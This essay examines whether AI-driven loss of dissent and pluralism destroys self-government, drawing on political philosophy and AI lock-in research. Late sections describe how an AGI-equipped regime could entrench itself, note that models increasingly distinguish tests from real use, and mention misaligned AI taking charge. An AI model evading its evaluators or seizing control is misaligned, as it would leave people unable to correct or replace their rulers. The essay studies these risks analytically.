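# Whether AI-driven loss of political dissent and pluralism is a catastrophic loss of human self-government

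## What dissent, pluralism, self-government and catastrophe mean here

Political dissent is open disagreement with those in power or with prevailing opinion, and it ranges from speech and voting to protest. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make dissent rarer when a government uses it to find its opponents, when a company trains a chatbot to avoid certain subjects, or when citizens use it to work out terms that most of them accept. People disagree about how much a society loses in each case.

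A country where people have settled their disputes and one where the police suppress opposition can both have quiet streets, a government that polls well and newspapers with little political quarrel. Counting protests or asking people whether they approve of the government would not tell the two apart. In the first country, people fought over land and taxes for twenty years. They held votes, the losing side kept its party and its newspapers, and eventually most people stopped arguing because they could live with the result. In the second, software searches camera footage and phone records for people likely to organise an opposition, and the police visit them before they have called a meeting.

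Moscow is a partial real example of the policed kind. Its metro has a facial recognition system, Sfera, which the city introduced to make paying fares easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before anyone had planned a new protest. We cannot tell from these reports how many protests would otherwise have taken place.

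If AI spread this kind of calm to many or all countries, would their peoples have lost the power to govern themselves, and would that loss be a catastrophe?

### Self-government, dissent and pluralism

Self-government is a people's effective power to choose, contest and replace its rulers and laws. A people can lack this power even if it approves of its rulers and laws, or holds elections, as the policed country may well do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the relation between people and rulers as one of control. Voters control a government because rulers who act against the voters' goals lose office, which narrows the rulers' options. Rulers can reverse the relation by narrowing the people's options, for example by restricting speech, and AI makes this easier if rulers can use it better than the people can.

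Pluralism is the lasting presence of different political views and of organised groups that can compete for influence. It does not always go together with dissent. A country can have frequent protests but no party, union or newspaper able to take up the protesters' cause, while a country with several strong parties can go a year with hardly any dissent. A low-conflict society, meaning one with little open political disagreement whatever the cause, may therefore be pluralist or not. A society that is quiet because its disputes are settled also has contestability, which a society kept quiet by policing lacks. Contestability means that people subject to a decision have a real opportunity to challenge it and get it changed.

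"Less dissent" can mean that people hold fewer views, that they express fewer, or that the views they express have less power to change decisions. Each can happen without the others. The political scientist Robert Dahl made nearly the same distinctions in *Polyarchy* (1971). He assumed that for a government to stay responsive to its citizens as political equals, all of them need unimpaired opportunities to formulate their preferences, to express them to one another and to the government, and to have them weighed equally, whatever their content or source.

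Fear mainly affects what people say. People who expect punishment may keep their opinions but stop voicing them (a chilling effect), or they may publicly praise a policy they privately despise (preference falsification). In a freer country, people may say whatever they like and still grow more alike in their opinions, because they take them from the same few sources.

The views people express can lose influence even when nobody interferes with what they believe or say. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, draft, March 2026) gives the example of an agency that invites public comments and reliably verifies who sends them. Officials have long taken length, polish and careful argument as rough signs of how much a citizen knows or cares. Once most people write with AI, those signs mean little, and the agency can misread the public even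 though every comment is genuine and admissible.

In the settled country, people hold and voice fewer rival views than they once did, but anyone who had second thoughts could still get a hearing and a vote. A fall in dissent is therefore not, by itself, evidence that self-government has declined.

### How AI could reduce dissent

AI could lower dissent by at least six routes:

- Surveillance lets police find likely opponents cheaply, so that they can stop a few organisers early and frighten many other people into silence.
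- Censorship removes material from view, as when a developer (or a government giving orders to one) makes a chatbot refuse a subject.
- Persuasion by AI can fit its arguments to each person's doubts and values, until an opposition runs short of supporters.
- Machine-written argument converges, because people who draft and think with the same few models pick up the same few ways of framing a problem.
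- Mediated agreement reduces conflict by a more welcome path: an AI system collects what participants say and looks for statements that opposing sides can both accept.
- Governments may cease to depend on citizens, since rulers who get work, administration and military force from machines have less reason to make concessions.

The coercive routes do not require very advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities run a policing platform that gathers biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority. Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found the platform combines advanced camera analysis with simple rules for deciding whom to detain. Censorship can also use existing tools. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that the methods that stop a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold historical facts or political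 opinions. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The effect of persuasion is less predictable, because those who pay for it do not always want agreement. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need public support for their policies and must spend money to shift opinion. As persuasion gets cheaper, elites that already have the majority pull the public towards consensus. Elites at a disadvantage push it towards a more even split, because a closely divided public is cheap to sway when they next want a different policy. This result is theoretical, but it counts against assuming that AI persuasion will produce unanimity.

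The claim about convergence is also narrower than it may sound. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not expect AI to convert whole populations to one ideology. They expect the range of arguments and problem definitions in public circulation to shrink, and they think this would be hard to correct: rival newspapers can attack a slanted article in public, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private. (Argument collapse is the name for one form of this, the tendency of essays by different language models to converge on the same few arguments.)

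AI-mediated agreement comes closest to the settled country. In 2024, after fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media, Taiwan convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the resulting law passed with support from several parties and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) introduce a handbook in which several chapters explore AI-mediated agreement. They also insist that democracies thrive on pluralism, so they see common ground as something people can reach while keeping their different views.

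The argument about dependence rests on a comparison with oil states. A government that lives on taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, and political scientists have found that governments living on oil revenue tend to be less accountable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that AI could similarly make governments less dependent on citizens for labour, administration and military service, all at once. In the past, people who lost influence in one of these areas could often press their case through another. If their influence weakened in all of them together, citizens might continue to disagree as much as before but no longer change anything.

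### Severity, scope and duration

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Humanity could survive an existential catastrophe. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) includes the example of an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation continues in a terrible form that it cannot escape.

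How bad an event is for those it affects, how many people it reaches and how long it lasts are separate questions. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Genocide is local and terminal, while a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Losses of dissent vary in the same way. The repression in Xinjiang is extreme and confined to one region, whereas a slight reluctance to discuss politics online could affect every country and do modest harm in each. A brutal world government that fell after ten years would be severe and global but not permanent. Permanent or near-permanent cases are called lock-in, a change after which some important feature of society is very likely to persist for a very long time.

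Duration is also the hardest of these to judge at the time. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world with the help of AI. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, nobody living shortly after the takeover could be certain that one had occurred, because the regime might still fall. An alternative is to define the term by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On that definition, a takeover could count as an existential catastrophe as soon as it seemed likely enough to be permanent.

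Greaves lists permanent totalitarian rule among the cases that a definition of existential catastrophe should cover, and she describes a regime under which most future people have very low welfare. A world without dissent, however, might be comfortable. She allows that a sufficiently large loss of some value other than welfare could count in principle, so anyone who calls the permanent loss of dissent in a comfortable world an existential catastrophe has to show that self-government is valuable enough for its loss to qualify.

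### Four positions, and why the question arises now

Some argue that a people without dissent no longer governs itself, even if it is content. Others go further and argue that a lasting, worldwide loss of dissent would be an existential catastrophe. Defenders of a low-conflict society answer that stability and agreement are benefits, and that open political struggle does real harm. Still others accept that losing dissent would be a grave harm but deny that it would be a catastrophe. Their view fits laws that define catastrophic AI risk by deaths and property damage.

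Some of these views are compatible. Someone can believe that the policed country has lost self-government and still expect it to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail.

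The question is fairly new in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Researchers there have mostly worked on the faults of individual models, such as toxic or biased answers, and on disasters in which AI escapes human control or helps someone to kill on a large scale. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (February 2026), argued that this leaves out "sociopolitical" risks. It uses the term for threats to collective self-determination, a society's capacity to articulate its own interests and realise them through accountable institutions. Better behaviour by the model will not, for example, stop a government office from being overwhelmed by a million polite, well-argued submissions.

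The February paper held that such risks would persist even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. The March draft separates risks that persist however well developers align their models, such as floods of submissions, from risks that alignment methods help to cause, such as the narrowing of argument. It also adds the concentration of power to the list of dangers. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang are among its authors, although, according to a footnote, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. Ball and Hackemann complain that alignment researchers have studied the unintended harms of their methods but largely neglected deliberate misuse by governments and companies.

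Others share this concern about power. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports that 55% of a panel of experts on European AI policy were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, compared with 46% for disinformation. Several panellists added that near- and medium-term harms to society worried them more than long-term existential risk. Work on the subject has also become more exact. *PowerBench* (2026) cites Stead and Hobbs, whose definition of extreme power concentration has three parts: some group acquires power, others lose it, and the arrangement becomes entrenched.

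The evidence is thinnest on entrenchment. In the March draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond to critics who expect societies to adapt to AI as they did to the printing press and the internet, through new habits, procedures and forms of oversight. They reply that institutions may have years to adapt where they once had decades, and that AI may weaken the political and organisational capacity that adaptation requires. If that weakening reinforces itself, they argue, harms may outpace adaptation. The mechanisms they describe give reason to expect damage to self-government, but they have not shown that the damage would be irreversible.

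## The case that a people without dissent no longer governs itself

The loss of self-government can be real without being permanent, since a people could lose it for thirty years and then win it back. The best-known arguments that the loss is real are older than AI. John Stuart Mill, Robert Dahl, Philip Pettit and John Rawls each gave reasons to think that a free people needs an opposition, or will at least produce one. Their reasons differ enough that refuting one would not refute the rest.

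All four would object to police who jail the opposition. A harder case is a contented country in which nobody has ever punished an opponent. Its citizens began routinely asking AI assistants about politics, found the answers sensible and gradually came to want much the same things. Unlike the people of the settled country, they never argued out their differences. Opposition parties closed for lack of members, and opposition newspapers for lack of readers. Forty years later the constitution still protects free speech and the country still holds elections, but with only one list of candidates.

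### Correcting mistakes

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), took it for granted that a government with interests of its own should not tell people what to think. He worried more about a government that silences a minority with the people's approval. His premises are that rulers and majorities can both be wrong, even when they feel sure, and that people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience alone is not enough, because someone has to argue about what the facts show. A society that silences its opposition therefore loses its means of finding mistakes. It also loses its reason for confidence in its opinions, since Mill thought people may rely on an opinion only when opponents have had every chance to refute it and have failed.

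Mill was writing about truth, but his argument also applies to self-government, because the power to repeal a law is of little use to people who cannot find out that the law is bad.

The argument as stated does not apply to the contented country, because nobody there silenced anyone. But Mill also considered agreement that arises freely. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and he thought this healthy when the doctrines were true and dangerous when they were false. Even when a doctrine is true, he thought, people who never hear it challenged forget the grounds for it and eventually what it means. He wanted teachers to find a way to press the difficulties on students as hard as a real opponent would. By this standard the contented country has done nothing wrong, but it is running a risk, because it will be slow to notice if its laws are bad.

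An AI system could take the place of dissenters by arguing against every bill, with a better command of the evidence than most opposition parties have. This is probably the main objection to applying Mill today. Mill would answer that people need to hear arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest.

Some evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens reads briefing papers, talks in small groups and questions experts. *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood's review of the research, reports that participants with balanced briefing papers still learned mostly the facts that suited their existing views, and that talking in small groups corrected most of that bias. People in groups with more varied attitudes also learned more facts about policy. This supports Mill's view that a written summary of the other side is a poor substitute for opponents. It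 does not settle whether the opponent has to be sincere, or human, because the other participants may have helped simply by answering back.

### A real chance to disagree

Dahl cared less about whether a society reaches the truth than about who gets to decide. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, built his theory on political equality. As O’Flynn and Sood explain it, this principle has two parts: everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, and everyone has an equal right to say what those interests are. Dahl concluded that a people governs itself democratically to the extent that its way of making binding decisions meets five criteria:

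- Inclusion means that all adults who must obey the decisions belong to the body of citizens that makes them.
- Effective participation means that citizens have adequate and equal opportunities, from start to finish, to raise questions and argue for the outcome they want.
- Enlightened understanding means that they have adequate and equal opportunities to work out, in the time available, which choice would serve them best.
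- Voting equality means that at the decisive stage each citizen's choice has the same weight, and nothing except those choices counts.
- Control of the agenda means that the citizens alone decide how questions come up for decision.

Most of these are opportunities, which still exist when nobody takes them. The contented country can claim that anyone may propose anything and that nobody wants to.

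A people without dissent has more difficulty understanding its options and controlling the agenda. O'Flynn and Sood describe a citizens' assembly in British Columbia that reviewed the province's electoral system. Its members could recommend a new system, but the legislature had to stay at 79 seats. This excluded systems that need many seats, including one that, according to some commentators, might have given the stronger local representation most members seemed to want. The limit narrowed the members' choices even though nobody stopped them from speaking. If citizens learn from AI assistants which policies are realistic, whoever trains the assistants can narrow citizens' choices in the same way, perhaps without meaning to.

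In *On Democracy*, Dahl (2015) argues that the institutions a large democracy needs include a right to speak without danger of severe punishment, and sources of information that neither the government nor any other single political group controls. A right to look for such sources is not enough if none exist. The contented country protects speech, but it fails this requirement if its newspapers have closed and its AI assistants all depend on the government or on one company with political aims.

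Citizens of the contented country might find this argument condescending. Dahl presumes that adults are normally the best judges of their own interests, and these citizens have already made their judgement. But the presumption covers only judgements that people had a fair chance to form. O'Flynn and Sood warn that if participants in a deliberative poll get unbalanced information, opinions that have stopped changing may show only that one-sided persuasion worked. Forty years of steady opinion could have the same cause. Dahl's argument still counts against the contented country if its people heard only one side, but not if they heard competing sides and agreed anyway.

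### A kind ruler beyond challenge

Mill's argument depends on the chance of error, and Dahl's partly on ignorance. Pettit's would hold even if the rulers were always right and the citizens knew everything relevant. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere at will in their basic choices, whether or not anyone uses that power.
2. Every state interferes with its people, since it taxes them, makes laws and punishes those who break them.
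3. This interference leaves people free only if they share equally in controlling it, through a form of control that does not depend on the rulers' goodwill.
4. Therefore people whose rulers are beyond challenge are not free, however well the rulers treat them.

The idea comes from Roman thinking about slavery. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, quotes the eighteenth-century radical Richard Price, who wrote that people under masters "cannot be denominated free", however kindly the masters treat them, and held that the same is true of whole communities. A benevolent despot might protect all citizens from one another, but he would still decide alone whether the protection continued, which Pettit calls domination.

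In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) calls for popular influence that is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". Each citizen must have a share in it, it must not lapse when someone powerful withdraws permission, and it must push the state in a direction that people find acceptable.

Contentment is not one of these conditions, and Pettit explains why in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), a paper about the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin compared freedom to open doors. He argued that if people were free whenever they could have the option they preferred, a prisoner could become free by learning to like his cell. Berlin therefore required every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that if open doors were enough, people could become free by winning the doorkeeper's favor, so freedom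 also requires that no doorkeeper have the power to shut the doors.

If a citizen of the contented country who changed her mind could found a party, get a hearing and win office, then its rulers can still be challenged, and the absence of opponents alone does not make the people unfree. But Pettit thinks that rulers stay within their limits partly because citizens are ready to resist them, and rulers who have met no resistance for forty years have little reason to expect any. Citizens may keep their rights while the rulers' good behaviour comes to depend on the rulers' own character. Of the four arguments, this is the strongest against the contented country, because neither good laws nor well-informed citizens would solve the problem.

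The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit asks for too much, because some person or group will always be strong enough to interfere. He suggests that people are free from subordination if the powerful are "resolutely disposed" not to take advantage of their power. This suggestion is more appealing if machines govern, because developers might build an AI administrator whose good intentions don't fade as a human ruler's can.

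Pettit replies that interference need only be difficult enough, or have bad enough consequences for whoever interferes, that people have no reason to live in fear or deference. It need not be impossible. He adds that Kolodny's test does not cover cases such as an employer who uses a contract to stop staff from moving to a rival, which limits their choices without making them anyone's social inferior. A further answer is that the AI administrator's intentions would work like a constitution if citizens had chosen them and could change them. Otherwise the AI would be the citizens' master, though a kind and unusually steady one.

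If self-government means an effective power to choose, contest and replace rulers, Pettit's conclusion follows almost immediately. But a reader who cares only about how well people's lives go may accept every step of the argument and still not think that much has gone wrong.

### Uniform belief as evidence of oppression

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, argues that reasonable people disagree because they have to balance different kinds of evidence and values, and no method leads them all to the same balance. If people are free to think and speak, he argues, they will develop and continue to hold many "comprehensive doctrines", his term for general views of what is valuable in life, such as Catholicism, Marxism or utilitarianism. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, concludes that public agreement on one doctrine "could be maintained only by the oppressive use of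 state power". In his view, medieval Europe needed the Inquisition to preserve its shared Catholic faith. So when a whole society holds one doctrine for generations, there is reason to suspect oppression.

The argument does not cover every kind of agreement. Rawls hoped that Catholics, Muslims and atheists could all support the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. Such agreement on a constitution is no cause for suspicion unless people have also come to share one answer to the question of how to live.

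But the contented country has no oppression in it. If such a country is possible, it is a counterexample to Rawls's claim, which is empirical. Rawls wrote that we know these facts about pluralism by common sense, from history and from the political culture around us. That history includes no society in which most people took their hard questions to the same few AI systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that lasting uniformity arose in 1 free society out of 100 and in 40 oppressive ones out of 100. If a country had seemed equally likely to be free or oppressive, learning that its beliefs were lastingly uniform would put the odds of oppression at 40 to 1. If shared AI advisers raised the figure for free societies to 20 in 100, those odds would fall to 2 to 1. Uniformity would still be a reason to investigate, but it would not settle whether the country was oppressive.

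Rawls's change of mind shows how much depends on the empirical claim. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a just society whose members all accept the same comprehensive liberal doctrine. He later gave up this picture because he thought free institutions made such a society impossible. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he added that achieving it would require the oppressive use of state power, whether the doctrine was a comprehensive liberalism or the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther. His objection therefore concerns what it would take to create such a society and keep it united. If AI could do both without oppression, the objection would lose its basis.

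Defenders of Rawls have two replies. The first is that the kind of stability matters. In *Justice as fairness*, Rawls argues that citizens must support their institutions out of a reasoned and informed allegiance, so it isn't enough that "the means of persuasion or enforcement can be found" to keep an arrangement stable. Clever persuasion can fail this test, just as force can. Bernard Williams's test of consent has a similar purpose, since it discounts acceptance that the rulers' own power has produced. The second reply is that widely shared doctrines tend to become "oppressive and stifling", as Rawls noted in 1987, so a uniformity that began innocently may not stay innocent.

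The second reply is another generalisation from history, and AI could falsify it too. The first is stronger, but it changes the argument. We can no longer infer oppression from the fact that people agree, and have to look at how they came to agree. Gerald Gaus, in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, restates Rawls's claim as one about attempts to unite a society on a doctrine. Perhaps nobody in the contented country attempted this. Rawls's argument therefore gives us reason to look closely at the country, but to condemn it only if the agreement turns out to have bypassed people's own reasoning.

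### Conflicts without a final answer

Rawls leaves open whether some doctrine is true, but Berlin thought that many questions have no single right answer. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he argued that real values conflict, such as liberty with equality or justice with mercy, that no common scale can rank them for every case, and that any choice between them involves a loss. A government that declares such a choice settled for good is therefore mistaken about the values themselves, even if everyone agrees with it. Berlin also thought that belief in a final harmony of values had helped people justify mass killing.

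But values can conflict without people conflicting, since everyone in the contented country might prefer safety to privacy. Berlin even allowed that a liberal-minded despot could leave people much personal liberty, which is why Pettit thinks his account of freedom is incomplete. The best answer on Berlin's behalf is that the loss remains even if people accept it. Someone the police track by mistake, or a child born thirty years after the decision, may value privacy much more than the people who gave it up did, and needs a way to reopen the question. Berlin's view therefore supports letting people contest decisions, but it does not show that a people with no quarrels has ceased to govern itself.

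The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argued that every political consensus excludes somebody, and that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for their views while accepting each other's right to do so. She called this agonistic pluralism, from the Greek word for a contest. When the main parties all agree, she warned, discontent loses its legitimate outlets and extremists pick it up. White (2014), in a survey of democratic theories, takes up the worry about an "oppressive consensus" and suggests that republican theories such as Pettit's might balance the wish for reasoned agreement with the need for contest. (Critics of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for divided groups to endorse, have a related concern.)

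Mouffe would probably deny that the contented country could be as it seems, since she would expect that some people had been excluded without anyone noticing. One could object that no agreement would ever satisfy her, but she does predict that suppressed conflict comes back in uglier forms. Forty quiet years would count against that prediction, unless the state had become good enough at detecting discontent to head it off early. In that case the country would be managing its opponents, and would no longer be the contented country described.

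### Disruptive protest in 2026

Holdo (2026), a political scientist at Lund University, puts protest at the centre of the case for dissent. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* begins with Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who refused to leave a blockade she had helped to organise at the entrance of OpenAI. Holdo describes her as the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Holdo argues that citizens have a responsibility to disrupt harmful developments as well as a right to criticise them, and that AI threatens their ability to do either. The authorities can use AI to watch protesters, and Holdo cites reports of facial recognition in the policing of protests in the United States, Hungary and India. AI also reorganises daily life so that people find it harder to question what is happening.

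Holdo writes that scholars of democracy have never seriously disagreed about the need for protest, and counts even Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century defender of strong government, as a supporter of this view. According to Holdo, Hobbes held that a state rests on consent which its subjects may always revoke. Pettit instead reads Hobbes as using the idea of a contract to defend absolute rule, and as arguing that a people who dismissed their sovereign would cease to be a people. The supposed agreement among scholars is therefore weaker than Holdo suggests.

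Better support comes from the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, whom Holdo cites for the idea that disruption forces people to face what they have preferred not to know. This adds to Mill's argument. The citizens of the contented country could read an opposing view, or hear one from an AI system, and soon forget it, but a disruption such as a blocked doorway would be harder to ignore.

Contestability does not obviously require letting protesters block entrances, though. A state can punish people for obstructing an entrance and still hear their complaint, and the San Francisco district attorney presented the verdict as a matter of public safety. Holdo's defenders can answer that ordinary channels work best for people who already have an audience. The contented country has no protests for the police to watch, so how far Holdo's argument applies there depends on the claim about daily life.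 Holdo supports the claim about policing with recent cases, but does not measure whether people who rely on AI question less than they used to.

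## The case that a lasting loss of dissent would be an existential catastrophe

A country that loses its opposition may regain it if its own people or outsiders can still bring about change. If every country became like the policed one or the contented one, and nothing could change them back, all later generations would inherit the loss. Ord classes such a world with human extinction because people "locked into a failed world with no way back" would also have lost humanity's future.

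Applied to dissent, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity's potential consists of the good futures still open to it.
2. An event that permanently closes off almost all of those futures is an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies.
3. A lasting, worldwide loss of dissent would close off almost all of them, because people who cannot challenge their rulers or their received opinions have no way to change course.
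4. Therefore such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Ord argues for the first two premises. The third needs separate support because it assumes that the loss could last and that a world without dissent would be much worse than the futures it replaced.

"Permanently" is less strict here than it sounds. In a passage quoted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a web page from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord writes that a dystopia has to be a turning point after which humanity is much more likely to collapse or die out than to fulfil its potential, but that it need not last for millions of years or be impossible to escape. A world tyranny that ruled until an asteroid killed everyone would qualify. If a tyranny fell and left humanity's chances intact, it would be a dark age, which Ord excludes however terrible it was.

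### Worlds that none, some or most people want

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by whether their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, a few people impose the system on the rest of the world. Ord called one version "a world in chains" in an interview with Andy Fitch. He thinks Hitler and Stalin proved that a regime can become an imperial superpower and still keep extreme control over its citizens, though it is unclear whether either man aimed to rule the whole world or could have made his regime last. Police have since gained better technology for finding dissenters, while dissenters have gained the internet and encrypted messages, and Ord thinks the balance could shift toward either side.

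An undesired dystopia is a system that nobody wants but nobody can escape alone. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. The system survives because the first person to stop would die. Open dissent might end it if enough people could voice it at once. A more realistic version could begin with governments that replace officials and soldiers with AI only because rival governments are doing so.

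A worldwide version of the contented country would be a desired dystopia, if it is a dystopia at all. The EA Forum entry's example of a desired dystopia comes from Bostrom, who imagined people handing over work to digital minds until no conscious beings were left. The machines might keep building impressive things and claiming that their lives were worth living. Too few people asking whether the machines felt anything would be enough to bring about such a world, without any police force silencing anybody.

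### Why past tyrannies ended

In the twentieth century, totalitarian rule in Germany, the Soviet Union and China ended or softened within a few decades. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident. In *What the Future Holds*, a post with extracts from the essay, he accepts that if totalitarianism is inherently short-lived, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. He suspects it was an accident, since Germany lost a war and the other two countries changed course after Stalin and Mao died.

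Caplan argues that a dying dictator needs an heir who believes in the system. But as long as free countries exist, the heir's generation can see that people there are richer and happier, and may lose faith. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards a world government, which would leave nothing to compare the regime with. 80,000 Hours gives reliable lie detection as an example of such a technology, because it would let a regime refuse to promote anybody who was not a true believer.

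Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours treats this as an estimate of the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, which it thinks is much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would still end at some point. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since a thousand-year tyranny would be horrific but, by Ord's test, might be a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe.

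The historical record is weak evidence either way. It contains a handful of totalitarian regimes, all of which had the example of free and prosperous countries elsewhere, so we cannot learn from it how a totalitarian government would fare without such examples.

Caplan also worries about how a world government might come about. Fascists and communists both persuaded people that a grave danger required great sacrifices, and a new danger, such as a pandemic that a small group could engineer, might persuade them again. (Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis uses the same kind of danger as an argument in favour of surveillance.)

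### How AI could keep a regime in place

Caplan's essay predates modern AI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what AI would change. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that an institution equipped with AGI could pursue fixed values for millions of years, provided the institution starts out with uncontested military and economic dominance. The argument has three stages.

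An institution must first preserve its values without error. Writing does this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a dilemma that a new technology has created. A regime with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders, and start up a fresh copy for each new case. Keeping that mind intact is a solved engineering problem. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others, and the institution trusts the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five, about once in 100,000. Storing the copies on different continents reduces the risk that one earthquake or fire corrupts several at once.

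The institution then needs staff who stay loyal to act on those values. AI systems could do the work of soldiers, administrators and engineers. Their values might still drift as they learned about the world, as people's do, so the institution would regularly reset them to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put hard decisions to a vote among copies with different backgrounds. If some line of argument reliably changed the systems' values, the institution could forbid anyone to pursue it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such a ban could preserve values that would not survive philosophical scrutiny.

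Finally, the institution must stop anyone else from overthrowing it. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight processors that together probably matched the computing power of a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch each person around the clock would cost about $88,000 per person per year. Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and one more decade at those rates would bring the figure down to between $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could manage with far less surveillance, because it would only need to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into space.

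They also go through the forces that have changed governments in the past:

| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of rulers | Soviet policy changed after Stalin died | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or stand aside | Loyal machines do the soldiers' work |
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies ended the Aztec empire | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
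| New technologies and ideas | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant regime could outmatch any group that a new invention favoured, or halt research |

AI does not remove all of these by itself. Removing foreign rivals takes political union or conquest, and Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one. The death of rulers may also matter less than Caplan thought. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

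The most important change for dissent is that a regime's own forces could no longer rebel. Human regimes censor because their police and soldiers might come to agree with the opposition. A regime whose machines could not change sides would have little reason to care what anybody said. People could therefore suffer a lasting loss of self-government and still have free speech, crowded demonstrations and a lively opposition press, none of which would affect anything. Censorship would return only if the machines could be persuaded. Anyone who measured the danger by the amount of visible dissent would miss this case.

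Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be essential for liberal democracy to survive in the long run, and that people might want to make basic rights permanent. An institution could resist all change except through a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, it could prevent armed revolution but still let the population vote it out. Its rules would be very stable yet fully contestable. Whether lock-in is a catastrophe therefore depends on whether the people who live under the rules keep a way to change them.

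### How likely is any of this?

Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing about what is feasible, and only briefly discuss what is likely. They are especially confident about feasibility for a civilisation that stays on Earth, stops developing and lasts for millions of years. For a society that lasts trillions of years, they put the probability of feasibility at no less than 20%, though they lean towards thinking it more likely than not.

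One of their reasons for expecting some kind of lock-in is that even a small yearly chance adds up over time. If the chance of entering a permanent state were a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years, and roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for ten thousand. But the yearly chance may not stay constant, since people may get better at preventing lock-in. The calculation also covers every kind of permanent state, including a permanent democracy.

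The argument depends on AI that reliably does what the regime wants, a problem nobody had solved when Finnveden and colleagues wrote. They reply that a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem. With no competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods, and it would not need systems smarter than people. This reply relies heavily on testing the systems' loyalty in simulated crises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes loyalty harder to test. Finnveden and colleagues propose using testers at least as capable as the system under test and also examining its internal computations.

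If alignment fails, though, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would probably end up in charge, so a return to ordinary politics is unlikely. Rule by misaligned AI would be a different catastrophe, but people would have no more say under it than under a tyrant.

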